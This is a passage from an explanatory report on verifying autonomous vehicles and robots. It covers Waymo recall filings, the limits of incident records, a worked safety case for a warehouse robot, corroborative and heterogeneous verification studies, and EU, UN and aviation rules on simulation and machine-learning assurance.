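The filing does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how harmful a collision with the object would be. The low score for the utility pole was wrong, and the incomplete map removed a second safeguard. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post, suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. It also asks how the low score could have passed code reviews, simulation and road tests. Poles are common enough for engineers to test their scores directly on labelled sensor data, without needing all four conditions to coincide.

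### School buses, floods and roadworks

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two rules that could conflict:

- Stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm.
- Move on if the car is blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus.

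The second rule already existed when a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the release, the cars began to classify themselves as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the second rule overrode the first. Waymo corrected the rule as well as the prediction, by giving staying stopped the higher priority.

Model checking is well suited to finding such a conflict. The property to check is □ (B bus_stopped → ¬proceed). A checker would find that the beliefs "bus stopped" and "blocking a priority vehicle" together lead to a violation, even if the old prediction software never produced that combination on the road. The case also shows why changing one component can undermine test results for an unchanged rule.

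Waymo's cars received 12 citations related to passing school buses, and no collisions occurred. Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a school district's complaint that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended".

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) provides the clearest example of a wrong rule. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down and drove in. An attempt to prove that the car slows down whenever it believes the lane is flooded would have succeeded. Finding the mistake requires validation, in which someone who knows about floods asks whether slowing down is enough.

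The recall for motorway construction zones is harder to classify because Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that failed to recognise a construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a motorway ramp. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars detect closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction, so the first measures had not solved the problem everywhere. With the later update, a car also slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so safety depends less on the car identifying the zone with certainty.

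None of these five filings describes a simulated or track test of the remedy:

| Recall | Software copies | Remedy | Testing mentioned in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed truck | 444 | New software | Waymo "evaluated" it; no method given |
| Utility pole | 672 | New software and map | "Fully-validated" software; no method given |
| School buses | 3,067 | New software | "Successful validation"; no method given |
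| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development | None |
| Construction zones | 3,871 | New software and operating procedures | None |

Waymo may have done such tests. In a statement quoted in Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (2024), the company mentions "rigorously testing" its fix for towed vehicles, again without naming a method. But outsiders can't judge from the filings how well the remedies work beyond the original events.

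A sixth recall, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, followed collisions with gates and chains. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update*, the filing attributes these to how the car detected or responded to the object, so the cause could have been a wrong fact or a wrong rule. CBS News quotes the filing as saying that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, which is weaker than claiming to have eliminated them.

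### Matching causes to evidence

| Cause | Cases | Evidence that could have exposed it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact from perception | The Cruise impact, the utility pole, the labels in Tempe | Tests of the specific fact on labelled data; simulated cases built around a missing or changing fact |
| A wrong rule | The discarded positions in Tempe, the school buses, the flooded road | Model checking for the first two; expert review of the requirement for the flooded road |
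| Physical behaviour unlike the model | The towed truck | Recordings or track tests compared with the predictions; a monitor that does this during operation |

Assigning one cause to each case simplifies the evidence. The Tempe crash involved both wrong labels and wrong rules, and correcting either might have prevented it. The most useful fix may also be in a different component from the one that first failed. In the Cruise case, a more cautious rule could have compensated for poor perception.

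No investigator or company in these cases blames the car's own brakes, tyres or motors for responding differently from the model. Police tests in Tempe found that the Volvo could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, more than Uber's software would request. The parts of the reality gap that concern friction and motors therefore hardly appear in these cases, possibly because car makers have long experience with brakes and steering, or because operators avoid difficult surfaces, as Uber did by excluding roads with accumulated snow. Neither reason applies to every drone or warehouse robot, so these cases are poor evidence of how often physical mismatches cause accidents in other machines.

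### What incident records leave out

Official investigations concentrate on events that cause harm or attract attention. Before the fatal collision with a pedestrian, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car hit something in only two, a bent post and a parked car. Nothing in that record pointed to a fatal collision with a pedestrian. NHTSA opened its school-bus inquiry because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo identified the first known event through its own monitoring, and that event led to no citation, so the public might never have learned of it without the later events.

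The companies also hold most of the data. The NTSB relied on Uber for the sensor recordings, and the group that examined the Volvo's automation included one representative each from Uber and Volvo. The agency's independence and published timeline are reasons to trust the account, but outsiders cannot rerun the software. In all five Waymo filings in the table, the field for the cause of the defect is blank or marked "not reported", so readers have to infer the causes from descriptions of the defect and the events.

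Public information about the Cruise crash has similar limits. Koopman (2024), whose analysis is based on the published investigation, describes Exponent's technical part as redacted. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to produce the main report, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Early accounts can also be incomplete. According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits partly because the department believed Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

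The number of recalls is not a reliable measure of safety, because a recall can result from negotiation. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns unexpected braking, which could have several causes, including a wrongly perceived risk ahead. NHTSA had asked for the recall so that it could close its investigation. Cruise (2024) states that it disagreed with the agency's conclusion but filed anyway, and lists eight collisions that may have been related.

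Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times a vehicle handled the same situation correctly, and the filings rarely include that number. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when the school-bus problem occurred, which suggests roughly one citation per million miles. The share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally would be more useful, but the filing does not include how many buses they encountered.

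These public records also do not show which verification methods work best, because they contain only the faults that every earlier check missed and not those that each check caught. For example, if a model checker finds a conflict between two rules before release, that conflict does not lead to a school bus violation or a recall, so it never appears in the records.

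## How safety cases and regulators combine the evidence

Recalls and crash reports reveal a false assumption only after a vehicle has failed. Before a robot goes into service, its builders have to use the evidence they already have to argue that it is safe. That evidence usually comes from several methods, each covering a different part of the machine. Many industries use a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim that a system is safe under stated conditions. The claim includes the conditions because a robot that is safe on a dry floor may not be safe on a wet one.

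### A short safety case for the warehouse robot

Suppose the claim is that the robot rarely hits a stationary crate on the dry floor of one warehouse, at up to 2 metres per second. The robot has to detect the crate from at least 2 metres away, issue a brake command and stop in time. With invented test results, the case might look like this:

| Step | Evidence | Result, at 95% confidence for tests | What remains open |
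|---|---|---|---|
| A crate ahead leads to the belief "obstacle" by 2 m | 299 approaches to crates, no late or missed detection | Fails in at most 1% of approaches | Whether crates and lighting in service resemble those in the tests |
| The belief leads to a brake command | Proof about the planner | No exceptions | Whether the belief is true and the motors obey |
| The command leads to a stop within 1.2 m in simulation | 2,995 random simulated runs, all within 1.2 m | Fails in at most 0.1% of runs | Whether the simulator matches the real floor and brakes |
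| The real stop is at most 0.7 m longer than the simulated one | 299 paired tests, all within 0.7 m | Fails in at most 1% of runs | Worn brakes, and anything else that the tests did not include |

The two distances add up to 1.9 metres, so the robot stops 10 centimetres short of the crate if every step holds. The probability that at least one step fails is no more than the sum of the limits:

1% + 0.1% + 1% = 2.1%

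This is true even if the failures have a common cause. But confidence in the total is lower than in each part, because each of the three test results has up to a 5% chance of being misleading. The guaranteed confidence in the total is therefore only 85%. To reach 95% overall, the engineers would need about 98.3% confidence in each limit, which raises the number of tests per limit from 299 to 408.

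A robot that approaches 50 crates a day could hit about one a day without contradicting this safety case. The real rate may be far lower, but the evidence does not show that. Lowering the total limit to 1 in 10,000 through tests alone would take about 123,000 failure-free runs for each of the three tested steps. Changing the design is more practical, for example by adding a different kind of sensor or slowing the robot until a collision is harmless.

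The argument can fail even if every row of the table is correct, because one row may not establish what another relies on. For example, if the testers counted a detection at 1 metre as a success, the first row would not support the last two. The proof must also cover the version of the planner that the robot runs, and either somebody has to keep the floor dry or a runtime monitor has to detect when it is wet.

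Writing the argument down also shows which evidence a change affects. If the builders retrain the network, they must repeat the detection tests but can keep the proof about the planner.

### Disagreements between proof, simulation and experiment

In a safety case, different methods usually support different steps. Engineers can also apply several methods to the same requirement and investigate when the answers differ. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) call this corroborative verification and validation in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. They tried it on BERT 2, a robot that has a humanoid upper body and hands a table leg to a person. The robot lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the table leg, has a hand on it and is pulling on it.

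One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed, with a lower target of 60% for research use. The team wrote a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and guessed that each sensor was right 95% of the time. PRISM gave a success rate of almost 100%. In a physics simulator running the robot's real control code, 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the robot sometimes dropped the object, a failure the PRISM model did not include.

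The simulator also greatly overestimated how often the robot would drop the object. The physical robot picked it up and carried it 100 times and dropped it three times. Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Of the 12 failures, two were drops, seven came from the pressure sensor and three from the location sensor.

Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model barely changed its answer. The reason was a mistake in the model's structure:

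| Version of the formal model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor errors, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor errors, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| One result per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| With dropped objects added | 88.2% |
| With a rare software crash added | 88.0% |

The early versions let the robot take new readings until all three sensors were right or 100 seconds had passed, and assumed that each reading was independent of the last. If each sensor is 95% accurate, all three are right in 86% of rounds, so under that assumption six rounds in a row would fail less than once in 100,000 times. But the pressure sensor failed when a volunteer pulled too gently, and the volunteer would probably still be pulling too gently at the next reading. The measured rates counted failures per handover, not per reading. A comparison with hardware exposed this further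 example of persistent errors.

The final figure is easy to check by hand. A handover succeeds if the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the software all work:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The team also corrected the weights and materials in the simulator and allowed for gentler pulls. After these changes, 439 of 500 simulated runs succeeded (87.8%). One failure was the software crash in the last row of the table, which none of the physical tests had triggered.

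Webster and colleagues report the combined result as 87.9% ± 0.1%. The ±0.1% measures how closely the three methods agree, not the uncertainty in the robot's success rate. The team had fitted both the simulator and the formal model to the same 100 handovers, so the results were bound to be close. If the 100 trials were independent, 88 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 94% for the true rate. That interval is probably too narrow, because two of the ten volunteers accounted for seven of the 12 failures, and eight of the ten had experience in robotics. A stronger check would be to use the corrected models to predict the result of a new experiment, perhaps with a heavier object, before running it.

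The comparison also exposed a badly translated requirement. "If the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object" held in all 446 simulated tests that covered it but in only 88 of 98 physical ones. The simulator's monitor had encoded "the human is ready" as "the sensors report that the human is ready", so a sensor error could never count as a violation. In the laboratory, people judged the requirement by what actually happened. Webster and colleagues say that the monitor would need changing but do not report a corrected version.

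Some methods produced no evidence for some requirements. The volunteers were always ready, so the experiments could not test whether the robot withholds the object from someone who is not ready. The simulation tested this case 53 times without a failure, and model checking with PRISM showed that the formal model always meets the requirement. The simulated hand never came within 10 centimetres of the person, so only the experiments tested the speed limit at close range. The formal model contained no distances or speeds, so it could not be used to check that limit.

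### Four methods on a simulated Mars rover

*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) verifies each part of a simulated version of NASA's Curiosity rover with a different method. The simulated rover drives between four waypoints, and a program written in the GWENDOLEN language makes its decisions. The rover should skip a waypoint with high radiation and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind.

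| Part of the rover | Method | Example of what the team checked |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making program | AJPF | After a command to drive to waypoint A, the program eventually believes it is at A |
| Interpretation of sensor data | Dafny, a program verifier | The program chooses no action until wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Every command starts on the right component and eventually gets a reply |
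| Conditions during the simulated mission | Runtime monitors | Wind and radiation readings fit the assumptions in the Dafny model |

The team chose methods according to what each could handle. AJPF checks only agent programs, so it could not verify the messages. The rover's other software is in C++ and Python, and the team considered it infeasible to verify that code directly, so they modelled the software by hand and used monitors to check assumptions during operation.

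The main formal link between the four results is that the models guided what the monitors check. No theorem derives a property of the whole rover from the separate results. Cardoso and colleagues leave linking them in one framework to future work.

The AJPF result concerns the belief "at A", and the message check shows that the drive command gets a reply, but neither shows that a reply means the rover has arrived. If the wheels spin in sand and the software estimates position by counting wheel turns, it could receive a reply and hold the belief "at A" while the rover is still several metres away. A safety case would need a separate row for the step from reply to arrival, with evidence from driving tests. The study reports no tests on a physical rover.

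### What European rules require of simulated tests

Regulators have begun to specify how manufacturers of driverless vehicles must justify their simulators. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in the European Union for driving within a defined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle poses no greater risk than a human-driven one in comparable situations, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The per-scenario requirement matters because a vehicle could be safe on average but dangerous in the dark.

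Manufacturers may use simulation, especially for scenarios that are difficult to create on a track or road. But they must show that the simulator is valid for each scenario they use it for and that its results correlate with physical tests. Approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests that suit the vehicle's intended use, for example with a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy at 15 km/h.

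A separate part of the regulation explains how to judge a simulator's credibility. The manufacturer has to:

- record the versions, input data and assumptions of the simulator, and the training of the people who use it
- test the code and estimate numerical errors, such as those from rounding
- find out which parameters affect the results most
- compare simulated and real results using suitable measures, such as detection rates, positions over time or the moment braking begins
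- estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins to allow for it

The last two items resemble the measured bounds between simulator and robot, which engineers subtract from the simulated clearance.

The manufacturer chooses how much mismatch to tolerate and justifies that choice for the purpose of the test, because the regulation sets no numerical limit. This is reasonable, since an error of 0.15 metres matters much more in a narrow parking space than on an empty motorway. However, the result then depends heavily on how well the authority can challenge the manufacturer's reasoning. The authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests of the complete simulator set-up, but the credibility rules do not require these tests.

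Two provisions deserve scrutiny. The first lets manufacturers validate separate parts of the simulator, the integrated system, or both. In the Donkey Car study, the steering angles matched but the cars' paths differed, so a match between individual parts is weak evidence about the closed loop. Under the second, the validation scenarios should be sufficient to show that the simulator will perform the same way in other scenarios. No finite set of comparisons can guarantee this, so an assessor should ask for a physical reason to expect it.

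After approval, manufacturers must report serious events without delay and submit a yearly report showing whether the vehicle's safety in traffic is consistent with the earlier assessment. If not, the simulator is one of the things to re-examine.

The original scheme limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this limit, starting with automated parking, and leaves the rules on simulator credibility unchanged. It caps automated parking at 30 km/h and requires tests in which the car stops for the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object. A car could therefore pass the tests by stopping for everything the manufacturer specified, so validation has to determine whether the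 specification should include a crawling child.

### The UN regulation and aviation guidance

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for a regulation on automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation was not yet law in early October. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. It will not apply in countries that object or choose not to begin applying it then.

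GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises a parallel set of draft global rules, which require a safety case; tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads; and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. According to the report of a March session, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. This suits systems that differ widely in design, and manufacturers can't simply tune a car to a published list of tests. But a safety case can be persuasive and still wrong, so assessors have to check that each step supports the next, which is harder than reading a pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes draft guidance from May that covers simulator credibility and safety cases but adds no new obligations.

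The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) concentrates on how developers build and check a network. Engineers can trace the requirements for conventional aviation software to particular lines of code, but they can't trace a requirement to one of a network's parameters. The agency instead proposes "learning assurance", in which developers provide evidence about the data, the training and the finished network. They define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They also verify the network again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the converted network can differ from the one analysed in a proof. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not aircraft that make safety decisions without human oversight.

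### Separate components or end-to-end learning

The warehouse robot's safety case has separate rows for perception and decisions because the robot has a separate component for each. An end-to-end design, which uses learning all the way from sensor data to movement, may not be divided this way. Researchers disagree about whether the gain in performance is worth losing that separation.

Luckcuck, who favours separate components, argues that choosing an AI technique raises the same questions as choosing a person for the job, namely how anyone can check the decisions and how far they can trust the check. The best evidence for separate components is the faults that such checks find. A check with AJPF showed in minutes that a pilotless aircraft could hold two fuel levels at once, a fault that simulated flights had missed. Model checking could also have exposed the conflict between Waymo's school-bus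 rules. When a separate decision-making component fails, engineers can identify the rule responsible and correct it.

Supporters of end-to-end learning reply that the facts people choose to pass between components may leave out what matters. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that errors accumulate across separately developed modules, and that developers should train all the modules together to improve the final plan. The failures in Tempe and at GoMentum give this argument some support. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her label. In five of the six unsafe runs at GoMentum, the main fault came after perception. Better checking might have found these faults, but hand-designed interfaces and rules clearly cause failures of their own.

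There is good evidence that learned systems can be very capable. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski et al., 2016) reports that NVIDIA's DAVE-2, one of the designs in the Donkey Car study, learned to steer a full-sized car from less than a hundred hours of human driving. It steered for about 98% of a typical drive, counting six seconds for each human intervention, or roughly one intervention every five minutes. That was impressive for so little data but far from safe without a driver. More recently, learned controllers have beaten human champions in drone races, which supports learned control in general, including designs that keep perception separate.

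The evidence that end-to-end systems are safer is much weaker. Hu and colleagues report better plans than earlier systems on recorded drives, but a recording does not change in response to the plan, so errors cannot build up as they do when the system controls the car. Large-scale road tests include that feedback but take a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one. At Waymo's late-2025 rate of two million miles a week, this would take almost three years on a single version of the software. Perception in a car with separate components needs just as much testing, but engineers can test a rare combination of facts directly instead of waiting for it to occur on a road.

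The European rules are easier to meet when a system has separate components. They require a diagram that includes perception and decision-making, and a description of how each sensed variable affects the vehicle's behaviour. An engineer can write that description for a planner that takes ten facts as input, but can hardly do so when the input to a network is every pixel.

Some designs combine the two approaches. Hu and colleagues train their modules together but keep readable outputs for objects and their predicted movements, which a monitor could check. But if the planning network also receives other signals, its plans may not depend on those outputs. Corsi and colleagues instead put a small, partly verified network between a large learned policy and the motors. This limits what the policy can do without requiring anyone to understand how the policy works.

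The SO-101 tests are the only part of this evidence that compares the two approaches on the same machine and tasks. The real arm's success rate was 11 percentage points higher when a language model wrote explicit code to direct a learned policy than when the policy worked alone, but this difference could be due to chance. Researchers would need about 300 physical runs of each design to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of that size, and those runs would measure task success but not how often the arm injures someone.
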